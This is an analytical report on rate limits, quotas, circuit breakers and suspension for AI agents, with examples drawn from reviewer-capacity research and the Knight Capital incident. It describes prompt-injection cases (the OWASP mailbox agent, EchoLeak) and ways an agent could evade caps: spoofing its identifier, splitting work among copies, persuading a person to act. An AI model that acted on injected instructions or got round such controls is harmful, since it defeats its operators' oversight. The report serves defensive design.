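# Action-velocity limits for AI agents: rate limits, speed alarms and automatic suspension

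## What action-velocity limits are and why they are proposed

An action-velocity limit caps how many actions an AI agent may take in a given period, and stricter versions halt an agent that goes too fast. An AI agent here means a language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) that a developer has connected to tools so that its output can send an email, edit a file, run a command or move money. Engineers have long limited how often one client may call a web service. Similar limits are now proposed for agents because an agent can work for a long time without anyone approving the individual steps. Security bodies and vendors argue that a slower agent does less damage before somebody stops it, and that an agent that suddenly speeds up may have gone wrong. The first reason follows almost directly from arithmetic, but the second needs evidence that sudden increases in speed are a sign of failure.

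OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* describes a hypothetical assistant that a person has given access to their mailbox so that it can summarise incoming mail. (OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a community that publishes ranked lists of software risks.) The developer has used a ready-made mail extension that can also send messages. An attacker sends the person an email containing an instruction to search the inbox for sensitive material and forward it to a given address, and the model follows the instruction. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six government agencies, describes a similar case in which phishing emails cause a mail-monitoring agent to download malware.

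OWASP does not say how long the actions in its story take. If each search or forward takes two seconds, an invented but conservative figure, the agent performs 30 actions a minute. An owner who needs ten seconds to read and judge each log entry can review six a minute. After five minutes, the owner has reviewed 30 of the 150 logged actions.

An agent runs in a loop. The software around the model gives it the task and a record of everything so far. The model replies with a tool call, which is a request to use a tool, such as searching mail for the word "invoice". The software runs the tool, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. An action is one operation that reaches outside the model, such as a tool call, a shell command (an instruction to the computer's operating system), a payment or a message. Producing text does not count as an action by itself. *Excessive Agency in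 LLMs*, a guide from Coralogix, which sells monitoring software, makes the same distinction.

An action chain is a sequence of actions in which each follows from the last without a human decision in between. In the mailbox, an agent might search, then open and forward one message after another through the whole inbox. Chains can also go wrong without an attacker. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues from the GPT-4 period, points out that rare errors compound over a long sequence. If an agent gets each action right 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, it completes a chain of 100 actions without an error only about 37% of the time (0.99^100). At 30 actions a minute, that chain takes less than three and a half minutes.

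The same white paper counts scale among the benefits of agents, since one user can get many more actions done than before. Speed is therefore a good part of what the customer is paying for, and any velocity limit that slows an agent down takes some of that away.

Action velocity is the number of actions an agent takes in a stated time window, and the choice of window can determine whether a limit catches a burst. An agent that deletes 20 files in two seconds and then sits idle for the rest of the minute has a velocity of 10 per second during the burst but 20 per minute overall, so a limit of 30 per minute would not stop it. Velocity also does not reflect the size of an action, since a command that erases a whole disk counts the same as one that removes a single file.

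A velocity limit is a rule that delays, refuses or halts actions above a set velocity. It has to operate outside the model, either in the software that runs the tools or in the service that receives the calls. Coralogix gives the example of a refund limit written into the system prompt (the standing instructions that the model reads first). The model may ignore that limit once an attacker's text reaches it, so only the payment service can enforce it. An instruction to send no more than five emails an hour has the same weakness.

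### Five controls that people confuse

People use "rate limit" for several controls that work quite differently. The figures below are invented, and all apply to the mailbox agent.

| Control | What it measures | Effect on the mailbox agent |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | Actions per unit of time | Five emails go out each hour, for as long as the agent runs |
| Quota | Total actions | Fifty emails go out at any speed, then no more |
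| Spending cap | Money or computing used | The agent stops when the bill reaches $20, however many emails that bought |
| Circuit breaker | A condition that the operator fixed in advance, such as ten emails in one minute | Sending stops and stays off until somebody resets it |
| Manual kill switch | Nothing | The agent stops when a person decides to stop it |

A rate limit without a quota limits how fast an agent can do harm, but not how much harm it can do in total. An agent limited to five emails an hour can still send 240 over an unattended 48-hour weekend. A quota alone caps the total but lets the agent use all of it in the first two minutes.

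Spending caps mostly address a different risk, that of runaway bills. Invicti, a web-security vendor, reports that OWASP's 2026 entry on "unbounded consumption" calls for spending caps, cost controls that count tokens (the fragments of text that providers bill for), and circuit breakers on individual agents. The entry is concerned that an attacker can trigger very expensive computation for almost nothing, so limiting the number of requests no longer keeps the bill down. Money is a poor measure of other kinds of damage. An agent can cause harm by forwarding a confidential email, which costs almost nothing, and it may run up a large bill by reasoning harmlessly about a spreadsheet for an hour.

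A tripped circuit breaker keeps the agent stopped, whereas a rate limit lets it continue at the permitted pace. A breaker can trip on conditions other than speed, such as a run of errors or a single attempt to write to a forbidden address. When it trips on speed, it is the part of a velocity limit that suspends the agent. Full automatic suspension also saves the agent's state so that a person can review the work and resume it.

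A manual kill switch can stop an agent only as fast as a person can notice a problem and use it. Shavit and colleagues call the ability to turn an agent off a crude but critical backstop. As an intermediate measure, they suggest that the company running the agent could make it "time out" at intervals until a human has reviewed and reauthorised it. This works even if nobody has noticed a problem. However, it limits only how long the agent runs, and the agent can still act at any speed between time-outs.

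### Slowing harm and signalling trouble

OWASP's 2025 entry recommends rate limiting to reduce the number of undesirable actions that can occur in a given period, "increasing the opportunity to discover undesirable actions through monitoring" before significant damage occurs. OWASP lists rate limiting among measures that it says will not prevent excessive agency and can only limit the damage. The limit provides time to discover the actions, which is of little use if nobody is monitoring. Coralogix similarly reasons that a cap on tool calls gives the detection system a chance to flag the abuse before the loop expands.

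This first purpose does not depend on why the agent went wrong. OWASP defines excessive agency as a weakness that allows damaging actions regardless of what made the model malfunction, and the causes it lists include badly written prompts, poor performance, injected instructions and other agents that have been compromised. A cap of five emails an hour slows the agent equally in all these cases, whether it misread its owner's instructions or followed an attacker's.

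The second purpose, using speed as a warning, is more demanding because it requires harmful runs to be faster than the baseline, which is the range of velocities seen in normal work by the same agent on the same kind of task. Sometimes they will be, but an agent asked to tell 400 conference guests about a room change will hit an email limit just as the hijacked one does, and a hijacked agent that forwards one message an hour can stay within the normal range.

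It is easy to build a limit that slows an agent without alerting anyone. For example, a mail server could queue every message above five an hour and tell no one. A leak would slow to five messages an hour, but the owner might not find out for days, if at all. It is just as easy to build an alarm that pages the owner when it detects 30 forwards a minute but lets the mail go out in the meantime. Many designs will do both, since software that refuses an action can log the refusal with no extra effort. How useful that log entry is as a warning still depends on how often legitimate work hits the limit.

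Some harm involves too little activity for either function to catch. Coralogix describes EchoLeak, a real vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that resembles the mailbox story. The attacker hid instructions in an email as white text on a white background. Copilot read them, gathered sensitive data from the user's context and put it in the web address of an image, which was fetched automatically for display. One such fetch can be enough to leak the data. A cap that allowed any web traffic at all would let it through, and no speed alarm would go off.

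Operators could instead have a person approve every action or have a second AI read the log. Shavit and colleagues discuss both alternatives. A user who must approve many decisions considers each one more briefly, and they worry that approval could become a formality. A second model can keep up better than a person, but it may double the computing cost, and malicious text that hijacks the first model may also hijack the second when it reads the log. A counter costs little to run and doesn't read the text, so malicious wording can't affect it. This seems to be the best argument for counting actions, but counting has limits. Shavit and colleagues also note that an agent could get round a hard-coded restriction by, for instance, emailing a person and persuading them to take the forbidden action. An agent could also divide its work among ten others so that each stays below the cap. The remedy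 for this is to limit aggregate velocity, the combined velocity of all agents that serve one task, owner or target.

### Who asks for velocity limits

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, includes "action velocity" in the minimum telemetry of its draft agentic profile of March 2026. Telemetry here means the measurements that an operator should record while an agent runs. The profile also recommends pre-authorised automatic suspension for the most severe incident patterns, which means that the organisation decides beforehand which patterns justify a halt, so nobody has to approve one during an incident. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, did not issue the profile. Recording velocity is a weaker measure than capping it, since an operator could log every action an agent takes without refusing any.

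Government agencies have given more general advice. On 1 May 2026 CISA (2026), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, announced the joint guidance on agentic AI, written with the US National Security Agency and the cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The summary by the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advises organisations to deploy agents incrementally and keep them to low-risk tasks, with strict privilege controls, continuous monitoring, strong identity management and human oversight. On 24 July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published advice that comes closer to recommending a speed alarm. It calls for explicit limits on autonomous planning and execution, and suggests alerts for anomalous behaviour and mechanisms to interrupt or halt an agent. A speed alarm that triggers a suspension would be one way to follow that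 advice, but so would an alarm on unfamiliar recipients or odd hours.

OWASP explicitly recommends rate limiting, but its 2025 entry does not suggest how many actions an agent should be allowed, over what window or for which tools. It also offers no test or incident in which a limit helped. In the mailbox case, it lists a rate limit on the sending interface last, after three measures that would have prevented the leak: an extension that can only read mail, a read-only login, and a human who presses "send".

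OWASP (2025) published a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December. One entry covers cascading failures, in which a false signal passes through automated pipelines and grows. Aikido, a security vendor, lists rate limits, circuit breakers, isolation boundaries and advance testing of multi-step plans among the mitigations for that entry. In its example, a planning agent hallucinates and hands destructive tasks to several other agents, which is a reason to limit aggregate velocity. Coralogix reports that guidance on agentic applications recommends a profile for each tool, covering its permissions, the destinations it may contact and its maximum rate. Setting the rate per tool makes sense, because a mail assistant may have good reason to read a hundred messages a minute but rarely to send that many. Coralogix does not suggest a figure either.

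Excessive agency has risen on OWASP's main list. Coralogix reports that it ranked eighth in the 2023/24 edition, sixth in 2025 and third in the 2026 edition, which OWASP (2026) dates to 3 August. In its September announcement, OWASP (2026) said this edition drew on thousands of real-world incidents, and Michael Bargury of Zenity, a company that backs the project, singled out excessive agency as the risk on which expert judgement and the incident record agree most clearly. This is decent evidence that agents with too much power cause trouble, but it is little evidence that velocity limits would help, because a count of incidents does not show how fast the agents were acting or whether a cap would have given anyone time to step in.

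## How slowing an agent limits damage and gives people time

Whether a cap gives anyone time to step in depends mostly on three numbers. The burst allowance is how many actions the limit lets through at once, before the sustained rate applies. The rate is how many it lets through per minute after that. The intervention delay is the time from the first harmful action to the moment the agent actually stops. Suppose the mailbox agent has been idle, so its full burst allowance is available, and every action it now takes is harmful. It can use up the allowance straight away, and from then on it can act only at the sustained rate until somebody stops it. This gives an upper bound:

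*actions before the stop ≤ burst allowance + rate × intervention delay*

In an invented example, an agent with a burst allowance of 20 actions and a cap of 10 actions a minute could take at most 20 + 10 × 10 = 120 actions during a 10-minute delay. An uncapped agent working at 300 actions a minute would take 3,000 in the same time. That speed is plausible. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026), a specification for software that checks agents' actions before they run, puts agents at hundreds of tool calls a minute, though it takes this figure from earlier literature rather than measuring it.

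The damage can't exceed the number of actions multiplied by the most harm that one action can do. If no single action can cost the owner more than $50, cutting the number of actions from 3,000 to 120 lowers the worst case from $150,000 to $6,000. Using the average harm per action instead could underestimate the damage, because an attacker limited to 120 actions will probably forward the most valuable messages first. For the same reason, cutting the number of actions by 96% may cut the damage by much less.

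The same formula can be used to calculate how much time the limit gives an owner to respond. An owner who can tolerate 120 harmful actions has 24 seconds to stop the uncapped agent and 10 minutes to stop the capped one. If stopping the capped agent takes one minute, it can take at most 30 actions, 20 of which come from the burst allowance, so a team that reacts this quickly would gain little from lowering the sustained rate. If stopping it takes an hour, the maximum is 620 actions, and the burst allowance of 20 makes little difference.

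All this assumes that the limit applies to the combined action rate of all copies of the agent, since three copies with separate allowances could take 360 actions between them. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe a related failure in which an operator shuts down a supervising agent but the agents it launched keep running. They recommend platform-wide ceilings on the number of such agents and on their rate of calls. If a limit queues excess actions, and an operator stops the agent without clearing the queue, the queued emails will still go out.

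### How long it takes to stop an agent

The intervention delay has three parts: noticing the problem, deciding that it justifies a stop, and making the stop take effect. The owner of the mailbox might spot some odd forwards in the log, spend several minutes working out whether she asked for them, and then have to find the setting that withdraws the agent's access. A cap reduces how much the agent can do during this delay but doesn't shorten it. A speed alarm, if it works, helps people notice the problem sooner, and automatic suspension removes the wait for a human decision.

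The closest thing to a measurement of delay for AI agents comes from code review. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covers 11,429 reviews over seven months by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to open-source projects. The median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 hours in the early half of each person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the late half.

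These are waits for routine review, with no alarm going off, and they do little harm because the code normally waits too. But they give some idea of how long an agent's work can sit when people look at it only when they get round to it. Here is the bound for an agent that does not wait, with the same cap and burst allowance as before:

| Intervention delay | Most actions with the cap | Actions at 300 a minute |
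|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 30 | 300 |
| 10 minutes | 120 | 3,000 |
| 1 hour | 620 | 18,000 |
| 3.9 hours | 2,360 | 70,200 |
| 13.5 hours | 8,120 | 243,000 |

When the delay is long, the cap still prevents most of the actions, but the agent can forward 8,120 emails, which is probably the whole inbox. An owner who checks the log once a day needs a quota more than a rate limit.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

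The stock market provides a much better record of an intervention delay. On 1 August 2012 an automated system at Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, malfunctioned for about 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. The account below follows *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order with which the US market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), settled its case against the firm. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

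Knight's order router filled each customer's order by sending smaller "child" orders to trading venues until it had bought or sold the right number of shares. In late July Knight installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers, but a technician missed the eighth. That server still held Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. In 2005 Knight had moved the counter that made Power Peg stop once an order was complete, without retesting the function. So when flagged orders reached the eighth server, it kept sending child orders no matter how many shares Knight had already traded.

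Between about 8:01 a.m. and the market open at 9:30, before any damage was done, an internal system sent staff 97 automated emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. At the open, senior staff saw large positions building up in one of the firm's accounts. The technology team tried to find the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which set off Power Peg on those as well.

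By the time the orders stopped, 212 parent orders had led to 4 million executions covering 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight had unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of some stocks and sold short about $3.15 billion of others, meaning it sold shares it did not own. On average, each minute of delay added about 89,000 executions and $10 million in eventual losses.

People at Knight noticed a problem almost immediately after the open, so they spent nearly all of the 45 minutes deciding what to do and stopping the router. The SEC found that the firm had no procedure for halting a malfunctioning router and no guidance for staff on when to disconnect a faulty system. Its main monitoring tool generated no automatic alerts about the firm's exposure, did not display the limits it was meant to help staff enforce, and lagged when trading was heavy. A faster alarm alone would therefore have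 helped Knight little, especially since the firm had acted on none of the warnings it received in the 89 minutes before the open.

A flat cap on the order rate would have been hard to set, because Knight's router normally handled at least about 1% of all trading in US-listed shares. Limits aimed more closely at the fault look more promising. The SEC pointed out that Knight could have compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Knight had also set a $2 million limit on the account where the positions built up, but had not connected it to anything that could block an order. The positions would have passed that limit in about a second if they had grown evenly over the 45 minutes.

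The order describes how speed can turn "an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event". In *Useful Is Not Governable*, a commentary on what the case means for AI agents, meelod similarly attributes the failure to a mismatch between the machine and the institution around it, since the router could act faster than the firm could understand or stop it. The commentary also explains that a position limit has a clear meaning in trading, but an agent that writes code, sends messages and makes payments has no single equivalent, so its operator has to work out the harm per action separately for each tool.

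### Why a reviewer cannot check everything

A cap is unlikely to slow agents enough for a person to approve each action. Suppose three agents each take 20 actions a minute and one reviewer can clear 2 a minute. The backlog grows by 58 actions every minute, and after an hour it stands at 3,480, or 29 hours of work. *AI Space Physics* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI institutions, gives a formula for this, in which the next backlog is the current one plus new arrivals minus the reviewer's capacity, with a minimum of zero. If arrivals exceed capacity on average, the backlog and the wait both grow without limit.

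The wait also raises the damage bound. If the reviewer works through the log in order, a harmful action taken ten minutes after the start is about the 600th in line, and she reaches it at minute 300. By then the agents have taken another 17,400 actions. When detection relies on someone reading the log in order, a higher action rate therefore lengthens the intervention delay as well as increasing the number of actions taken per minute.

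*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), which covers the review of AI output in fields where errors have serious consequences, states that proper review requires V × L ≤ C. V is the number of items in a period, L is the reviewer time each item needs, and C is the reviewer time available. Here, 60 actions a minute at half a minute each need 30 minutes of review time every minute. One reviewer could read one action in 30 properly or spend one second on each. To check every action properly, the operator would need 30 reviewers or would have to limit each agent to one action every 90 seconds.

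Even that would leave no slack for actions that arrive in clumps or take longer to judge. *Queue & AI* (2026) models human review as a queue and finds that AI assistance can lower the average human time per task while raising the average wait. Some errors get past the reviewer and come back as rework, so a few tasks take a lot of attention and delay everything behind them.

A reviewer could check more actions by looking at related ones together. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest that an agent finish a logical unit of work and then present all of it as a list of changes. This suits drafts and code, where nothing takes effect until somebody accepts it, but it would not help with emails the agent has already sent.

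A practical limit does give alarms and sampling more time to catch problems. Suppose one of the three agents has gone completely wrong, so that 20 of the 60 actions each minute are harmful, and the reviewer reads two actions a minute at random. Over ten minutes she reads 20 actions. If she recognises harm when she sees it, her chance of catching at least one harmful action is about 99.97% (1 − (2/3)^20). If only 1% of the actions are harmful, that chance falls to about 18%. Sampling works well against an agent that keeps repeating a harmful action, which is also when a cap prevents the most damage, but it is a poor way to find a single bad action.

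### Oversight saturation

These calculations assume that reviewers work as well in the fifth hour as in the first. Reid and colleagues use "oversight saturation" for the point at which agents' activity overwhelms reviewers' attention, so that they over-trust the system or approve requests by reflex. They recommend setting a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer and requiring the system to slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers when the load exceeds it. This is in effect a velocity limit based on what reviewers can handle. To check whether reviewers are still paying attention, the operator can plant known errors among the requests and count how many are caught. This guidance is sensible, but Reid and colleagues do not report a trial of it.

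Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising an automated system wears down the attention and skill that supervision requires. They build on the "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983, which is that the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operator gets at handling its failures. They answer the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, by arguing that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as a plan unfolds. The distinction is fair, but this is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from chatbots and other kinds of automation. It does not establish how quickly a person reviewing agents' actions stops paying attention.

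Yu and colleagues have inconclusive data on this question. The overall approval rate for agents' code rose from 30.1% in the early half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the late half. The number of comments per review fell by 22% between people's earliest and latest reviews. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general. This pattern looks like habituation, but Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality, and the agents received updates during the study, so some of the extra approvals may have been deserved.

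Other evidence suggests that slowing the stream of requests would not be enough. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants saw permission prompts for actions that went beyond what the agent should have been doing. The human-in-the-loop group approved 40% of these actions, a second group approved 46%, and a third group, whose members had written their own permission rules, approved 67%. The third figure is not comparable with the others because that group saw only the actions that their rules had referred to them. The analysis covered only seven overreaching actions, so volume alone is unlikely to explain the approvals.

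Prompts can also be uninformative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of agents and file systems, found that user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports it examined. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt did not make clear what the command would do. For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Giving users more time per prompt would not help if they cannot see that code.

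*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a more hopeful finding, from measurements by the AI company Anthropic. Experienced users of agents approve more actions automatically, but they also interrupt the agent more often. If people are moving from approving each step to watching for trouble, a velocity limit suits the way they work, because the agent takes fewer actions before someone interrupts it.

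Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated how reviewer fatigue might affect an approval system. The simulated reviewer made no mistakes on the first 25 requests, then lost two percentage points of reliability with each further request, down to 20%. When the system referred 64% of actions to this reviewer, 42% of the dangerous ones got through. When it referred every action, 57% got through. An attacker who exploited this fatigue by hiding one malicious action among 50 harmless ones succeeded 40% of the time against a system that referred most routine actions to the reviewer. The result follows from the assumed fatigue curve, as Turan acknowledges, and no human reviewers took part.

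In the model, a reviewer's reliability depends on the total number of requests they have handled and never recovers, so spreading 300 requests over a day would not help. Real people presumably do recover, which is why Mitchell and colleagues propose enforced breaks and shifts. A cap meant to protect reviewers' attention would have to limit both how fast approval requests arrive and how many each person handles before a rest.

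### When one action is enough

The damage bound is only useful if the harm per action is small. If the agent can delete the company's only backup, a cap of one action an hour permits that deletion just as a cap of 300 a minute does. Agents have caused serious harm with single actions, as the incidents later in the report show. Errico argues that a filter can catch text before anyone sees it, but a payment or a database change may be permanent as soon as the tool runs. An agent with permission to read customer records and send email can also leak those records in two actions, which any reasonable burst allowance would permit.

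Harm is especially hard to undo once it leaves the organisation. Reid and colleagues note that once another organisation has received the data or the commitment, a firm cannot reverse the action on its own, and any recourse runs "at human or legal speed". One possible remedy they list is a cancellation window. If the mail server holds each outgoing message for 15 minutes and the owner stops the agent and empties the queue within 10, no messages are sent, including the first. A rate limit would let the first one through immediately.

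Another option is to require human approval only for irreversible actions. If 1% of the 60 actions a minute are irreversible, the reviewer gets about one request every 100 seconds and can keep up. This works only if the system can recognise irreversible actions. Errico would forbid some outright, such as dropping a production database, and judge others in context. If the context is unclear, as when an agent changes a password outside the usual maintenance hours, the system would hold the action until somebody can check it. People may disagree about how to classify actions. Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, and they agreed only moderately on how to classify 125 sample actions, though human reviewers might agree more or less.

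### What slowing an agent costs

A legitimate job of 600 actions takes two minutes at 300 actions a minute, but 58 minutes under a cap of 10 a minute with a burst allowance of 20. If one run in a thousand goes wrong, and we assume the ten-minute delay from the first example, the cap adds about 930 hours of waiting to prevent 2,880 harmful actions. That may be well worth it for an agent that moves money overnight, but it is probably a terrible trade for a coding assistant that edits files in a disposable copy of a project while a programmer waits. Users who find a limit unbearable may also look for ways around it, as they already do with approval prompts.

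In some jobs the delay is dangerous. Suppose a security agent has to disconnect 400 infected computers from a company's network. At 300 a minute it would finish in 80 seconds. Under the cap it would need 38 minutes, and the limit would help the attacker because malware could keep spreading from every machine still connected. Approving each step by hand would be no better, and meelod doubts that a person could inspect every step of a security agent working through thousands of alerts.

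If the same agent were wrong, it could shut down much of the company by disconnecting 400 healthy computers. But the operator can reconnect a computer in minutes, whereas restoring one that the agent has wiped may be impossible. This is a good reason to let the agent disconnect machines quickly but require approval before it erases anything.

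## How actions are counted and capped

An operator who wants an agent to disconnect machines freely but ask before erasing them needs software that checks each action before it happens. This software is usually a gateway, a program that sits between the agent and its tools and forwards the calls it accepts. Microsoft's draft specification *MCP Security Gateway* (2025) describes one for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. This gateway also limits the rate of tool calls and keeps an audit record.

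Suppose the mailbox agent tries to forward a message. The gateway identifies the calling agent and looks up its counter, which records how much of its allowance it has used. The gateway then passes the call to the mail server, holds it for later or refuses it, and logs the decision. It must check and update the counter in a single operation. Otherwise, if two calls arrive together, the gateway may read "nine of ten used" for both and let both through, so the agent takes eleven actions.

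A per-agent limit depends on identifying the agent reliably. In Microsoft's *Kill Switch & Rate Limiting*, a tutorial for the company's Agent Governance Toolkit, the gateway reads the agent's identifier from a header, a labelled line sent with the request. If the header is missing, the gateway counts the call under a default name such as "anonymous", so all unnamed agents share one allowance. An agent that could write its own header could still get around the limit by changing its name, since every new name starts with a full allowance. The identifier therefore has to come from something the agent can't alter, such as a login that the gateway verifies.

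The operator also has to decide what happens when the counter breaks. *Add rate limits to a gateway*, from Amazon's cloud-computing division AWS, explains that its gateway lets calls through by default if the rate-limit service is down or the gateway can't determine which group a call belongs to. This is called failing open, and it keeps customers' systems running, but AWS warns customers not to rely on rate limits alone as a security boundary. A gateway in front of an agent that moves money should probably fail closed, meaning it refuses the calls, even though every fault in the counter would then stop legitimate payments.

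### Windows and buckets

Suppose the limit is 10 actions a minute. The mailbox agent has been idle, makes 10 calls at once at 12:00:58, and from 12:01:02 tries again as often as it can. The gateway's counting method determines how many of the later calls get through.

The simplest method is a fixed window, in which the gateway counts the actions in each clock minute and then resets the counter to zero. If the limit is 10 actions per minute, an agent can make 10 calls just before the reset and 10 just after it, so the gateway admits 20 actions in four seconds. Scrimba's *fixed window counters*, a lesson from a coding school, reports the same effect in a test where 200 requests passed across a boundary despite a limit of 100. Attackers can work out the window's length by watching when the counter resets. However, the method needs only one number and one timestamp per client, and an operator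 can allow for the flaw by setting the limit at half of what the system can tolerate.

A sliding window covers the 60 seconds before each call. The exact version logs the time of each accepted action and counts those in the window. It would refuse everything until 12:01:58, when the first 10 actions become a minute old. A limit of 10,000 actions a minute may require storing 10,000 timestamps for every agent. *Rate Limiting Strategies*, the documentation for a programming library called limits, recommends this version only to users who need exact counts and can spare the memory.

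A cheaper version estimates the count from two fixed windows. Cloudflare's *How we built rate limiting capable of scaling to millions of domains* describes the idea, and Unkey's *request path* gives a formula that includes the cost of the new request:

*estimate = current count + previous count × share of the previous window still in view + cost*

At 12:01:02, the last minute still includes 58 of the previous window's 60 seconds, so the estimate is 0 + 10 × 58/60 + 1 = 10.67 and the gateway refuses the call. At 12:01:06, the estimate falls to exactly 10 and the gateway wrongly allows one call, even though the agent has already taken 10 actions in the last minute. The error occurs because the formula assumes the previous window's actions were evenly spread, but they all came at the end. The gateway then admits one action every six seconds.

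A token bucket separates the burst from the sustained rate. The gateway gives each agent a bucket that holds up to b tokens and adds r tokens per unit of time. (These tokens are permits, unrelated to the text tokens that model providers bill for.) Each action uses up one token, and the gateway refuses or delays an action if the bucket is empty:

*tokens now = the smaller of b and (tokens before + r × time elapsed)*

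Over any interval t, the agent can take at most b + rt actions, because it starts with at most b tokens, receives at most rt more, and uses one per action. The damage bound in the previous section follows from this limit. With b = 10 and r = 10 a minute, the agent empties the bucket at 12:00:58 and gets its next token at 12:01:04.

| Method | Actions admitted by 12:01:02 | Actions admitted by 12:01:57 |
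|---|---|---|
| Fixed window | 20 | 20 |
| Sliding log | 10 | 10 |
| Sliding estimate | 10 | 19 |
| Token bucket (b = 10) | 10 | 19 |

Only the log holds the agent to 10 actions in every 60-second period, though a token bucket can do the same if its capacity b plus one minute's refill is 10 or less, for example with b = 2 and a refill rate r of 8 a minute. Cloudflare decided against an algorithm with separate settings for average rate and burst, partly because the two are hard to tune. But separate settings are useful for limiting harm, because the operator can set each part of the damage bound independently.

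### Delaying or refusing

A gateway that refuses a web request normally replies with status code 429, "Too Many Requests", often with the number of seconds to wait. Microsoft's toolkit can also send a "slow down" signal earlier, by default once the agent has used 80% of its capacity. A gateway that delays a call queues it and forwards it when the limit allows, so the agent sees only a slower response from the tool.

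Refusing requests can create more traffic than it prevents, because agents may retry. An agent that retries ten times a second sends 600 requests a minute to a gateway that accepts only 10 a minute. If the gateway refuses many agents at once and gives them the same waiting time, they will all retry at the same time. The standard remedy is to double the wait after each failure and add a random amount, so that the retries spread out.

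*HIVEMIND* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) describes a run of 11 uncoordinated coding agents that shared one account with a model provider. Three failed with connection errors after using about 45,000 text tokens each. The researchers think all 11 would have finished if they had started five seconds apart. They built a proxy (a program that relays requests) that queues the agents' calls to the model and retries failed ones after growing, partly random waits. In tests with simulated agents competing for a limited service, 72% to 100% failed without the proxy and 0% to 18% with it. Limiting simultaneous calls without retrying failed ones still left 82% of agents failing in one scenario. These figures depend on how the simulated agents behave, since each one stops at the first error it cannot recover from.

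HIVEMIND is designed to get more work finished, and for that purpose delaying a call is clearly better than refusing it. The choice is less clear when an agent may be doing harm. A refusal may prompt the model to try the same thing another way, perhaps with a tool that has its own limit. A delay is less likely to do so, and it lets a person inspect the queue and delete calls from it, but the queue helps only if somebody inspects it. A queue can also hide a burst from a speed alarm that counts only completed actions, so the gateway should log both when each call arrived and when it ran.

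### What counts as one action

This report has so far counted each tool call as one action. That works for an agent that forwards messages one at a time, but an agent that runs a script to delete 10,000 records may make only one call. The number of calls also depends on where the gateway counts them. *R³-Bench* (2026), a test of how models share a limited budget among several problems, counts individual commands because a single reply from the model may contain none, one or several. This method counts every command in a reply, but it would still count the script that deletes 10,000 records as one command.

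The operator can instead count the effects, if the tool reports them:

| Unit | Who can count it | What a limit on it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | The gateway | One script that deletes 10,000 records |
| Records changed | The database | One change to the record that holds everyone's permissions |
| Recipients | The mail server | A whole customer list sent to one address |
| Money | The payment service | Leaks and deletions that cost nothing |
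| Text tokens | The model provider | A short command that erases a disk |

No single row covers the mailbox agent. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), which covers agents that run computer networks, sets separate limits on tool calls, text tokens, time and risk. AWS applies similar reasoning to bills in its announcement *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action*. A retry loop produces many requests, a hard reasoning task uses many text tokens, and a long research session may hold a connection open while sending very little. A limit on requests, tokens or connection time alone would miss the other two cases.

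Counting effects also creates a timing problem, because the gateway must decide whether to allow an action before it knows how large the effect will be. AWS's *Rate limit metrics* shows how this can let text tokens exceed a limit. The gateway estimates the size of the input, forwards the request and records the full count only after the model has replied. If five requests of 1,000 tokens go out together and each produces a 20,000-token answer, the total reaches 105,000 under a limit of 50,000 a minute. *Concordat* (2026), a framework for building agents, reduces this risk by capping the length of each reply at the number of tokens left in the budget. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proposes a more general rule, under which the gateway reserves the most that an action could use before letting it run. For the deletion script, this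 would require a database that rejects any command affecting more than, say, 100 records. The gateway could then count each command as 100 records.

A token bucket can easily count some actions more heavily than others. Microsoft's limiter lets the operator set how many tokens each request uses, with a default of one. A request that needs more tokens than the bucket can hold will never pass, however long the agent waits. If an email uses one token per recipient and the bucket holds 40, the agent can't write to 400 conference guests in one message. This may be the right result if a person can approve an exception, but it is irritating if nobody can.

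Operators can also require more tokens for actions that are harder to undo. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts actions into those that change nothing, those with an exact inverse, those that someone can make up for at some cost, and those that nobody can undo or make up for. For the mailbox agent, an operator might require no tokens for reading a message, 1 for adding a label, 5 for sending a meeting invitation and 20 for forwarding mail outside the company. With b = 20 and r = 10 a minute, the agent could forward one message outside at once and then one every two minutes, if it used no tokens on anything else. If the tokens required for each action are at least proportional to the worst harm it could do, b + rt limits the total damage as well as the number of actions.

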